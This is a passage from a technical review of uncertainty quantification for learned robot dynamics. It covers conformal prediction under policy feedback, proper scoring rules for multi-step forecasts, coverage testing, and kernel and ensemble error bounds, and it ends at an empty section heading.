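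Other methods treat each forecast horizon separately. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) gives each horizon its own target and step size, and guarantees long-run coverage at each one. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024) has the same kind of guarantee, but also uses recent errors to predict part of the next one, because successive multi-step forecasts overlap and so tend to have related errors. This often gives narrower intervals with similar coverage, especially at longer horizons. For long-run joint coverage, engineers could count a rollout as a miss if any of its steps falls outside its region, but they could then confirm a hit only after the last step.

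### Widening the region for the next policy

A planner that is about to change its policy needs a valid region before it has any feedback. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues get one by limiting how strongly other agents can react. They set the new radius to at least

q + b × (largest change in any command),

where q is the radius calibrated under the current policy and b limits how far a pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the car's commands. For example, q might be 30 cm and b might be 1 metre per metre per second. If the new plan never differs from the old one by more than 0.1 metres per second, the new radius is 40 cm. A pedestrian who would have stayed within 30 cm of the predicted path under the old plan stays within 40 cm under the new one. The limit applies to every possible plan, so the planner's search for a good one doesn't invalidate it.

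The plan also depends on the radius, which makes the requirement circular. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues either search for the smallest radius that satisfies the requirement or assume a limit on how much the plan changes per unit of radius. Multiplying that limit by b gives κ. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ), a weighted average of q and r. In a simulation with quadcopters, κ was 0.6 and the radius started at 8 metres. Calibration gave a q of about 1.3 metres, but the first update reduced the radius only to 3.8 metres, and it took five updates to reach about 1 metre. Their proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3, so it doesn't explain why the radius settled in this simulation.

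In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with a 90% coverage target, the method with the extra margin kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. Recalibrating after each policy change without the margin gave coverage close to zero in the early episodes. In the quadcopter simulation, even the methods without a margin avoided all collisions, probably because the other quadcopters had learned to stay out of the way.

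The weak point is b, which comes from Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian and can grow with the horizon as the compounding bound does. A pedestrian who either crosses or waits may switch from one to the other after a tiny change in the car's speed, and then no moderate b is valid. Engineers can estimate b from data, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate. They also need a safe radius to start from. Each episode's guarantee has a chance δ of failing because of unlucky calibration data. At the 5% used in the simulations, these chances add up to 100% over 20 episodes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that all 20 radii are valid.

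*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to groups of agents, where updating the safety margins changes the agents' behavior and therefore the distribution of scores.

### Limiting the policy instead of widening the region

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how far the policy may move. They start from a safe policy π₀ whose failure rate is at most α and an optimised policy π₁ that nobody has tested. The policy they deploy picks each action with probability proportional to

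min(π₁(action), c × π₀(action)).

Increasing c lets the policy move further from the safe policy and closer to the optimised one. For the robot, an action could be a sequence of 20 commands, and a failure could be leaving a tube of fixed radius.

To choose c, the method reweights the safe policy's data and estimates the failure rate for each candidate value, counting the unseen next run as a failure. It starts with the smallest c, increases it until the estimate exceeds α, and uses the last value that passed. Testing every candidate and picking the largest c that passes would introduce the same bias as picking the path with the largest predicted clearance.

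Capping the ratio also bounds the weights. In the two-command example, capping the ratio for the whole 20-step sequence at c = 3 raises the effective sample size of 1,000 trajectories from 26 to about 260. The drawback is that the robot follows a compromise between the two policies.

If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α) × ε, where ε is the average relative change in the chosen c when one data point is replaced. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the failure rate is at most 6.9%. The theorem assumes exact weights, but computing them would take too much computation because they involve every ordering of the data, so the practical algorithm approximates them. Prinster and colleagues note that the guarantee is only marginal.

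The tests included designing artificial sequences that mimic biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon violated the constraints. The method kept the violation rate under control, and setting the limit on that rate above 60% gave slightly better designs than setting no limit, probably because fewer evaluations went to unusable sequences. A warehouse robot would need a far stricter limit, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would reduce performance.

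### When people adapt to the predictor

Conformal Policy Control allows for pedestrians reacting to what the car does, as long as the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same distribution of outcomes. Over months, though, pedestrians may learn that the car always brakes and start stepping out in front of it. Engineers then retrain on the new behaviour, the car drives differently, and people adapt again. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies the point where this process settles, at which the predictor is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces.

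The sensitivity L describes how strongly the environment reacts to a change of predictor. When engineers replace one predictor with another, the data distribution moves by at most L times the distance between the two predictors, measured in total variation. The main theorem shows that if L is 1 or more, no method that uses a finite number of observations can guarantee, for every environment with that sensitivity, both the stated coverage at equilibrium and a region that excludes at least one outcome.

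The proof compares two environments that look almost identical, illustrated here as two towns where a car predicts the probability θ that a pedestrian will wait. For some small ε, the true probability is θ + ε in the first town, up to a maximum of 1 − ε, and θ − ε in the second, down to a minimum of ε. Each retraining therefore moves the prediction slightly up in the first town and slightly down in the second. At equilibrium, nearly everyone waits in the first town and nearly everyone crosses in the second, so the only informative region with high coverage is "waits" in the first and "crosses" in the second.

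But for any given prediction, the probability of waiting differs by at most 2ε between the two towns. If ε is 0.0001, we can match the random draws so that 1,000 observations are identical in both towns with probability at least 80%. No method can then reliably distinguish the towns, so the safe answer is "waits or crosses". Collecting more data doesn't help in general, because for any amount of data, some pair of towns has an ε small enough that the same problem arises.

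The theorem is a worst-case result, so a particular environment with L above 1 may still be easy to predict. It also concerns only the equilibrium. With ε = 0.0001 and perfect retraining from θ = 0.5, the first town takes about 5,000 rounds to reach equilibrium. In each round, engineers can calibrate on fresh data from the current predictor and get an ordinary valid region for as long as that predictor stays in use. The threshold of 1 depends on the measure of distance between predictors, which in the proof is the difference between their predicted probabilities.

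When L is below 1, useful coverage at equilibrium is possible, but the amount of data required grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². L = 0.5 requires about four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 about 100 times as much. In a partly simulated credit-scoring test, applicants changed their behaviour in response to the model. As this response grew stronger, the coverage of intervals calibrated on historical data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining towards equilibrium and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but made the intervals wider.

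Mahrous and Di Pietro advise estimating L from pilot deployments. If L is 1 or more, they recommend weakening the feedback by limiting how strongly predictions change decisions. For a car, this could mean capping how much its speed near crossings changes from one update to the next. But L is a maximum over all pairs of predictors, and a pilot tests only a few, so pilot data can't confirm that an assumed L is large enough, though it can reveal one that is too small. The same is true of the norm limit B for kernel models.

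## How multi-step probabilistic forecasts are scored

Engineers can measure how often the sets contain the true outcome on a particular system, even when they can't confirm a theorem's assumptions. Researchers compute statistics from forecasts and outcomes, but each statistic detects only some errors, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the goal of probabilistic forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. A forecast that always gives the robot's long-run distribution over the warehouse is calibrated, but it isn't sharp enough to plan with.

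### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast distribution and the actual outcome into one number. Gneiting and Raftery treat this number as a reward, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats it as a penalty, so lower is better. A rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

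Some plausible rules are not proper, such as the linear score, which is the probability density a forecast assigned to the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery tested it on 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made by an ensemble of five weather simulations. They centred a normal distribution on the ensemble mean and set its standard deviation to the ensemble's spread times an adjustable factor. Typical errors were 1.55 times the spread, so the best factor should be above 1. Four proper scores were best at factors between 1.62 and 2.41, but the linear score was best at 0.05, which amounts to claiming near certainty.

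The log score is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the forecast density at the outcome y. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. On its own it would favour a forecast with no spread at all, and the second term corrects for this. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and for a single-valued prediction it equals the absolute error. Researchers can estimate it from sampled rollouts. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

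σ × [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the error in the robot's predicted position after 20 steps has mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the network predicts a standard deviation of 5 cm.

| | Network states 5 cm | Network states 10 cm (correct) |
|---|---|---|
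| CRPS if the prediction is exactly right | 1.2 cm | 2.3 cm |
| CRPS if the robot ends up 10 cm away | 7.3 cm | 6.0 cm |
| Average CRPS | 6.1 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Average log score | 4.53 | 3.72 |
| Actual coverage of the 90% interval | 59% | 90% |

The overconfident forecast scores better when the prediction happens to be right, but worse on average. Its average CRPS is only 8% worse, even though its 90% interval misses the true value 41% of the time. Two models can therefore have similar CRPS but very different coverage. Scores from different test sets are also hard to compare, because some systems are easier to predict than others.

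The log score rises much faster than the CRPS as misses get larger. If the robot ends up 50 cm from the overconfident prediction, the log score is 53 and the CRPS is 47 cm. At 100 cm, the log score is 203 and the CRPS is 97 cm. The CRPS is therefore more robust to outliers, but large misses may matter most for verification.

### Scoring a whole trajectory

The average CRPS over 20 steps depends only on the forecast for each step separately. If the model draws a fresh error at every step while the real robot drifts steadily to one side, the average CRPS can still be as good as possible. Two common scores instead compare whole trajectories. The energy score replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between trajectories:

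ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The variogram score of order p compares the differences between pairs of steps i and j:

VS = Σ over all i, j of ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p )².

The energy score is strictly proper. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) explains that the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. In the variogram score, a bias that is the same at every step cancels out, so a forecast that is 30 cm too far left throughout scores the same as a correct one.

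Studies disagree about whether the energy score or the variogram score is better at detecting wrong dependence. According to Alexander and colleagues, Pinson and Tastu found in 2013 that mistaking perfect correlation for none changed the energy score by only 7%. In Alexander and colleagues' own simulations, based on prices, exchange rates and interest rates, the variogram score with p = 0.5 did best. In the simulations of *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), the energy score did best. Percentage changes can't settle which score is better, because a 7% change is harder to detect the more the score varies between test cases.

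In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) calculated how often each score would distinguish a wrong forecast from the true distribution with 30 test cases and a false-alarm rate of 5%. They made each error just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time. The table gives detection rates for five of their 19 types of error, averaged over problems of different dimensions. Where the table shows a range, it covers two ways of computing the same score.

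| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high in every dimension | 77–84% | 76–83% | 10% | 38% |
| Spread too small in every dimension | 45–57% | 50–61% | 78% | 31% |
| All correlations missing | 8–9% | 21–25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlations within pairs missing | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| One component of a mixture missing | 9% | 9–10% | 8% | 7% |

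The CRPS detects missing correlations barely more often than it raises false alarms. The Dawid–Sebastiani score detects them best, but it uses only the forecast's mean and covariance, and the correlation tests favoured it by using normal distributions. The energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of test cases to match the log score. The log score can rarely be used for rollouts because it needs the density of the whole trajectory. According to Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, even the distribution at a single later step is generally intractable for a nonlinear network.

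Larger errors are easier to detect, but a single score can still miss them. In a test on solar power data, Marcotte and colleagues removed all correlations from the forecast. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, while the CRPS did no better than chance. When they instead added a constant to every forecast, the CRPS always detected the error, the energy score detected it 19% of the time, and the variogram score did no better than chance. This is a good reason to report several scores. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) reports the energy and variogram scores for the gaps between vehicles, where velocity errors accumulate from step to step much as prediction errors do in a world model's rollout.

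### Coverage, width and histograms

Scores help choose between models, but verification requires the coverage itself. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) suggests reporting a per-step score, a calibration check and a trajectory score, plus joint coverage when a band is meant to contain the whole path.

Coverage per horizon is the share of test runs in which the region for a given step contained the outcome. It doesn't determine joint coverage, which is the share of runs in which the regions for all steps contained their outcomes. Suppose a 20-step forecast is tested on 100 runs and the region for each step misses in exactly ten of them, for 200 misses in total. Joint coverage is 90% if the misses all occur in the same ten runs and 0% if every run has two. If misses at different steps are independent, expected joint coverage is about 12% (0.9²⁰). Coverage of 90% at each step is therefore compatible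 with any joint coverage from 0% to 90%.

Coverage has to be read together with width. The interval score combines them. For an interval from l to u with a permitted failure rate α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, or zero if y is inside).

Gneiting and Raftery compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 steps of a simulated series whose noise level depends on its current value. All three had coverage within 0.1 points of 95%. The interval based on the true conditional distribution had an average width of 4.00 and an interval score of 9.55. An interval that ignored the current value had an average width of 5.45 and a score of 16.09. The third was the narrowest, at 3.79, but its score of 10.64 was worse than the first interval's because it shrank to a single point when the series was most variable. With the third interval, the robot would have no safety margin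 on the wettest tile.

The error-to-spread ratio divides the root-mean-square error of an ensemble's mean by its spread. A reliable ensemble of M members should have a ratio of √((M+1)/M), because its mean averages only M draws. This is 1.10 for five members, so the corrected ratio for the air-pressure ensemble is about 1.41. If each member is a network that outputs only a single value, the spread leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, so a ratio above 1 may partly reflect randomness in the system.

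The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If a continuous forecast is calibrated, PIT values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so their histogram is roughly flat. For an ensemble, the equivalent is a rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome falls at each rank among the members. A U shape indicates too little spread, a central peak indicates too much, and a slope indicates bias (Bröcker, 2018, *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*). With the 5 cm forecast above, 26% of PIT values would fall below 0.1 and another 26% above 0.9.

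Rank histograms can be flat at every step even when the forecasts get the dependence between steps wrong. To check that dependence, researchers use a pre-rank function to reduce each trajectory to one number, then rank the real trajectory's number among those of the forecasts. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) uses functions that measure scale, dependence and how central a trajectory is. For the robot, a useful function would be the smallest clearance from the shelves during the rollout. *Assessing the calibration of high-dimensional ensemble forecasts using rank histograms* (2013) showed in simulations that histograms of these ranks can reveal errors in dependence over time that a test at any fixed time would miss.

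### Ranking errors and sizing them

If a planner uses uncertainty only to avoid its least reliable predictions, the uncertainty estimate needs to be larger where errors are larger. The Spearman correlation measures this by comparing the ranking of predictions by stated uncertainty with their ranking by actual error. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) describes another measure, the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). To compute it, researchers remove the most uncertain predictions first and plot the average error of those that remain. They then do the same with the largest actual errors removed first. AUSE is the area between the two curves, so 0 means the ranking is perfect.

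A verifier needs the predicted standard deviations to be the right size, which the two ranking measures don't test. Dividing every standard deviation by 10 changes neither measure, because the order stays the same. But if the errors are normal and the original sizes were right, coverage of the 95% intervals drops to 16%. Conversely, a model that predicts the same standard deviation everywhere can have an error-to-spread ratio of 1 even though it can't rank errors at all.

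Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, found that the spread of a ten-network ensemble predicting river flow in western Canada ranked errors well but was too small. The AUSE was 0.071, close to perfect, but errors were about twice the corrected spread at ordinary flows and about four times the corrected spread at the highest predicted flows. For flows above any in the training record, the ratio was 18, although grouping days by observed flow can bias this figure. Ranking days by predicted flow alone worked almost as well as ranking them by spread, so a low AUSE means little without a simple baseline.

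### Overlaps, averages and small samples

A robot that drives for 10,000 steps can start a 20-step forecast at almost every step. Neighbouring forecasts share 19 of their 20 steps, so a single skid can cause many misses. Bröcker shows that when a reliable ensemble forecasts L steps ahead, ranks at least L steps apart are independent, but closer ones may not be. The usual test for a flat rank histogram assumes that all ranks are independent, so he develops one that estimates their correlations. A simpler remedy is to keep every twentieth forecast, which leaves about 500. The standard error of a 90% coverage estimate is then 1.3 percentage points, whereas wrongly treating all 10,000 forecasts as independent would give 0.3 points.

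Averages can also hide local failures. If the regions cover 100% of outcomes in the first ten steps and 80% in the last ten, pooled coverage is 90%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 pretrained forecasting models on 55 datasets. Calibration error was 40% larger on average when it was measured at each horizon and then averaged than when all horizons were pooled. Errors also cancelled between high and low predictions. When one model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, although the model looked well calibrated overall. However, splitting the data adds noise, because coverage in small groups deviates from the stated level by chance. When the paper grouped forecasts by predicted value, the measured error increased, but for most of the models about half or more of the increase was this kind of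 noise.

Many experiments are too small to support strong claims. Marcotte and colleagues list six common forecasting benchmarks on which researchers typically use between 5 and 57 test windows. One has 5,790 time points, but studies typically use seven for evaluation. If 100 independent test runs all stay inside their regions, that supports a joint coverage of only about 97% at 95% confidence. A claim of 99% requires 299 runs without a miss, or 473 with one. Even if the true coverage were 99.5%, the chance of seeing no misses in 299 runs would be only 22%. To support the same claim for wet tile alone, when one run in ten is on wet tile, engineers would need about 2,990 runs, all under the policy they intend to use.

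## Experiments on kernel bounds, alone and against neural networks

The kernel theorem needs the right kernel and a valid upper bound B on the RKHS norm of the true function. In simulation, researchers construct the true function, so they know its norm exactly. They can therefore measure how often the function falls outside the uncertainty set when B or the kernel is wrong.

### Guessing the norm bound

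In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. They used the band μ ± 2σ, a common rule of thumb, instead of computing β from the theorem. On average, the function left this band at one or more points in 27% of the data sets.

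The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for that average, so for most functions the band failed either almost every time or almost never. An engineer works with one fixed function, such as a robot's response to one floor, and fresh data won't help much if the band nearly always fails for that function. The 27% probably overstates failures close to the data, because the paper describes checking the band over a range four times as wide as the measured range.

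Fiedler and colleagues then tested SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trial. SafeOpt applies the same kernel bound to the controller's performance at each setting rather than to the dynamics. It tries a setting only if the lower end of the interval and a limit on the function's slope together put performance above a safety threshold. The table covers 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. The permitted failure rate is 1% where the theorem sets β.

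| How the interval was set | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, by rule of thumb | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| Theorem with B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Theorem with B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Theorem with B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |

The theorem's 1% limit on the failure rate applies to each function separately. With B = 2.5, the worst function failed at 13 times that rate, but the average over functions was below 1%, so a test that only checked the average would miss the problem.

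With the correct B, the theorem's β is the norm plus a noise term. Here that exceeds 10, so the rigorous intervals are more than five times as wide as μ ± 2σ. In nearly a third of runs, SafeOpt couldn't certify any new setting as safe. This helps explain why published implementations set β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of none that had used a rigorous value.

Some of the width is avoidable. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) points out that a standard bound multiplies the whole noise term by σ, which overstates the effect of noise in unexplored regions. The paper's own bounds are tighter, especially for kernels with short length scales, which treat inputs as similar only over short distances. But a better noise term doesn't reduce the contribution from B, which made up most of β in the SafeOpt experiment.

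### A wrong kernel

Fiedler and colleagues also gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, this time with Matérn kernels. They report unsafe trials in 12.6% of all runs, but only 9.4% for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, since the average across functions can't exceed the rate for the worst one, but both are far above 1%. Making the length scale of a Matérn-3/2 kernel four times longer can multiply a function's norm by up to eight, so a norm bound B that is correct for the true kernel may be much too small for the wrong one.

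*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of plain Gaussian process intervals, with a nominal level of 95%, on simulated dynamics. The intervals predict the part of the dynamics that the known linear model leaves out. In the first system, that part is the square of the velocity. The second system has three connected water tanks, and the intervals predict the missing part for each tank.

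| Kernel | Velocity system | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 34.0% | 99.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| Matérn-3/2 | 27.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Matérn-5/2 | 74.5% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Quadratic polynomial | 100% | 94.8% | 81.5% | 88.1% |

No kernel in the table is a safe default. The Matérn-3/2 kernel had the worst coverage on the velocity system and the best on the tanks. With the squared-exponential kernel, the typical error on the velocity system was about five times the average stated standard deviation. A larger B would not have made the rigorous theorem apply here, because this kernel's RKHS contains no polynomial except zero, so a squared velocity has no finite norm in it.

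Approximations that speed up the computation can reduce coverage further. In a separate comparison on the velocity system, an exact Gaussian process covered 90% of test points, while sparse versions that summarise the data with 20 to 40 points covered between 5% and 15%. On the tanks, sparse versions of the same sizes covered about 94%.

Tonini and colleagues used their model inside a controller that explores while trying to stay within safety limits. In the first three rounds on the velocity system, coverage was 37%, yet the controller violated no constraint in any of the 12 rounds. They describe the safety check as conservative because it assumes the worst case at every step. The lack of violations therefore isn't evidence that the uncertainty sets are valid.

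When the kernel is wrong, more data may not improve coverage. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) used a Matérn-3/2 kernel to model a simulated function generated with a squared-exponential kernel. At low and medium noise, coverage tended to fall as observations accumulated. At high noise, the intervals shrank more slowly and coverage was less affected. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) corrects the variance when the kernel has the wrong smoothness. Its intervals had the best coverage of the methods compared, but their coverage was still well below the nominal level when the mismatch was severe.

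Some experiments found that using the wrong kernel did little harm. Fiedler and colleagues saw essentially no difference when they used a squared-exponential kernel for Matérn-3/2 functions, and suspect that the correct length scale mattered more than the kernel's type. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested a rule that ends a search once the best setting found is probably close to the optimum. The rule succeeded in all 200 runs when only the kernel's smoothness was wrong. But a verifier needs bounds that contain the true function at every input, which is a harder requirement than stopping near an optimum.

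### Fitting the missing quantities to data

Engineers usually choose the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the measurements. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain why this can make intervals too narrow. When data are scarce, short and long length scales may fit them almost equally well, but the method still selects one. If it is too long, σ grows too slowly away from the measurements. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, cites safety violations from this kind of error and says it isn't always clear how to set such values for a truly unknown function.

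Capone and colleagues find a range of plausible length scales and build one interval that is valid for all of them. This widens the interval by a factor of √(upper limit/lower limit) for each input. The warehouse robot has six inputs (four state numbers and two wheel commands), so knowing every length scale to within a factor of two makes the interval eight times as wide. The general formula also adds 2‖y‖/s to β, where ‖y‖ is the length of the measurement vector and s is the noise level. With 100 measurements of size 1 and noise of 0.1, this term is 200, which makes the interval useless. The paper allows a smaller term when changing the length scale barely changes the prediction, and a smaller factor for some kernels. The guarantee also becomes Bayesian, because it assumes that the function and its length scales are drawn from known priors.

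Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate B instead. They generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, compute their norms, and choose a B near the top of the range. B was too low for two of 200 test functions, or 1%, when they had allowed 10%. Their algorithm also tuned a controller for a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. In simulated control tasks, SafeOpt often violated the safety limit when the guessed norm was small, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when it was large.

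The success rate depends on assuming that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues generated the test functions in a similar way, so the test favoured the method. They acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, and that the assumption amounts to a prior on f. If a robot's floor has a narrow strip of wet tile, the function describing the robot's motion could have a much larger norm than any of the 1,000 functions.

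Fiedler and colleagues avoid B by certifying a setting as safe from just a limit on the function's slope and a limit on the noise. Their algorithm uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next. In the same tests it made no unsafe trials, was almost always able to start, and found better settings on average than SafeOpt with the correct norm. Both algorithms used a slope limit computed from the true function, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when that limit is wrong.

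A slope limit is still easier to justify than a norm bound, which, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers can't currently derive from typical engineering knowledge. The drawback for a world model is that a slope limit needs a lot of data. A slope limit alone gives an interval that widens in proportion to the distance from the nearest measurement, and with six inputs, halving that distance everywhere takes about 64 times as many measurements.

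### Boats that choose where to measure

*Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues, November 2026) directly compares kernel and neural uncertainty in simulated oil-spill monitoring. Four boats measure oil at points on a 100 × 100 grid. A model estimates the rest of the map and the uncertainty of those estimates, which a planner uses to choose where the boats go next. The model learns a fixed spatial map rather than dynamics, so there is no rollout in which errors could compound, but the planner's choices do shift the data that the model receives.

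The study compared a Gaussian process with three neural methods: an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout (repeated predictions from one network with random units switched off) and an evidential network, which outputs its prediction and uncertainty in a single pass. The networks trained on 1,600 simulated spills with measurements along random paths. The Gaussian process had no such training and refitted its kernel to the current mission's measurements at every step.

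The table gives the final map error with a planner that searches several moves ahead, on a scale where 1 represents a cell covered in oil. The other two columns, size error and ranking error, give ranges across five planners. Size error, in thousandths, compares the stated variance with the actual squared error. Ranking error measures how poorly the uncertainty identifies where the largest errors are, regardless of the uncertainty's scale.

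| Model | Map error | Size error | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.054 | 1.9–7.2 | 0.089–0.161 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.135 | 15.9–71.5 | 0.031–0.067 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.067 | 9.3–12.4 | 0.049–0.087 |
| Evidential network | 0.020 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.011–0.020 |

The ensemble's map error was lowest, at 0.074, after a fifth of the travel budget. The error then nearly doubled as the ensemble collected more data, while its stated uncertainty fell. The evidential network reconstructed the same spills from the same measurements with an error of 0.020, so the measurements were good.

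Casado-Pérez and colleagues traced the failure to where the boats measured. In training, a median of 22% of the measured cells lay on the spill, but the share was 49% to 82% for fleets guided by the neural models. To isolate this effect, they kept each fleet's paths and applied them to a different spill. For the ensemble-guided fleet, the share of measurements on oil fell from 56% to 41%, and the ensemble's excess error over the evidential network fell from 0.116 to 0.064. The number of measurements hadn't changed, so their concentration on the spill explains much of the failure. Training on measurements collected by the planner might reduce it.

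The Gaussian process kept improving throughout the mission, probably because it had no training distribution that the mission's data could fall outside. However, its σ depends mainly on where the boats have measured and only weakly on the values they measured, so planners that used it sent boats across clean water. With every planner that used σ, the measurements collected with the Gaussian process produced worse maps than those collected with the evidential network, even when the same network reconstructed the maps from both sets of measurements. The Gaussian process was also slow, with a median of 2.9 seconds per prediction against 16 milliseconds for the ensemble.

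This comparison doesn't test the kernel theorem, because the Gaussian process used a refitted kernel and no norm bound. The study also scored the size and ranking of the uncertainty instead of the coverage of a set. The evidential network's results are impressive, but they have no coverage guarantee, and the network was trained and tested on spills from the same kind of simulator.

### Kernel bounds on learned features

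Deep kernel learning combines the two approaches. A network φ converts each input into a list of features, and a kernel compares these features instead of the raw inputs. In the simplest version, the kernel is φ(z)ᵀφ(z′), so the model is a weighted sum of the features. The network can learn patterns such as typical spill shapes, and the kernel formulas still give μ and σ.

The bounds still hold for such a kernel if f lies in its RKHS, and Lahr and colleagues explicitly include kernels built from a finite list of features. For a weighted sum of 50 features, some choice of 50 weights must reproduce the robot's response exactly at every state and command. For a real robot, such weights almost certainly don't exist.

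Bounded noise partly solves this problem. Suppose some weighted sum with a norm of at most B is within η of the truth everywhere. Engineers can treat the mismatch as extra noise, replace the noise limit w with w + η in the formula for β, and add η to the final interval. This works because Lahr and colleagues allow biased and correlated noise, and the mismatch will be both. The resulting interval is valid, but it depends on two unknown numbers, B and η, and no one can confirm a limit on either from data.

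Training the features on the same measurements used to compute the bound also breaks the probabilistic theorem's assumption that the kernel is fixed before the noise occurs. Engineers can avoid this by training the network on one part of the data and computing the bound from the rest, as Franssen and Szabó did for Bayesian last layers. The bounded-noise guarantee doesn't need this split, because it holds for any kernel for which B is valid, even one trained on the same measurements.

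Learned features can also make a kernel model's σ small in unfamiliar places, where it should be large. Suppose the network was trained only on dry concrete and assigns wet tile the same features. Measurements on the concrete then shrink σ just as much on the unmeasured tile. If the robot responds differently on the two surfaces, no B is large enough, because every function in the RKHS has the same value at both. An ordinary kernel on raw positions would have kept σ large on tile far from the measurements.

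The interval is therefore guaranteed to contain the truth only if the learned features can represent it with a known norm and a known mismatch. Coverage is only as reliable as the assumptions that are hardest to check. For kernel sets, these are the norm bound B and, where a network supplies the features, the adequacy of those features. A verifier needs separate evidence for these assumptions before treating the 95% of a 95% kernel set as a probability about the real robot.

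## Experiments on the spread of ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble's spread doesn't depend on a norm bound, but no practical theorem relates the spread to the ensemble's actual error, so experiments have to show whether the spread is larger where errors are larger and whether it is the right size.

Ensembles became a standard tool for learned dynamics after Chua, Calandra, McAllister and Levine used them in 2018 to control simulated robots. Each of their networks outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty, and the planner samples rollouts that reflect both. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on image, text and advertising data. Calibration got worse as the test data moved further from the training data, but deep ensembles were affected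 least. Several algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from recorded data alone, later subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the ensemble members disagreed. In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared such penalties under the kind of shift that a new policy causes, and reported rank correlation and linear correlation with the true error separately. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, treats that comparison as the closest precedent for a more detailed test, which also measured coverage.

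### One quadruped, ten episodes

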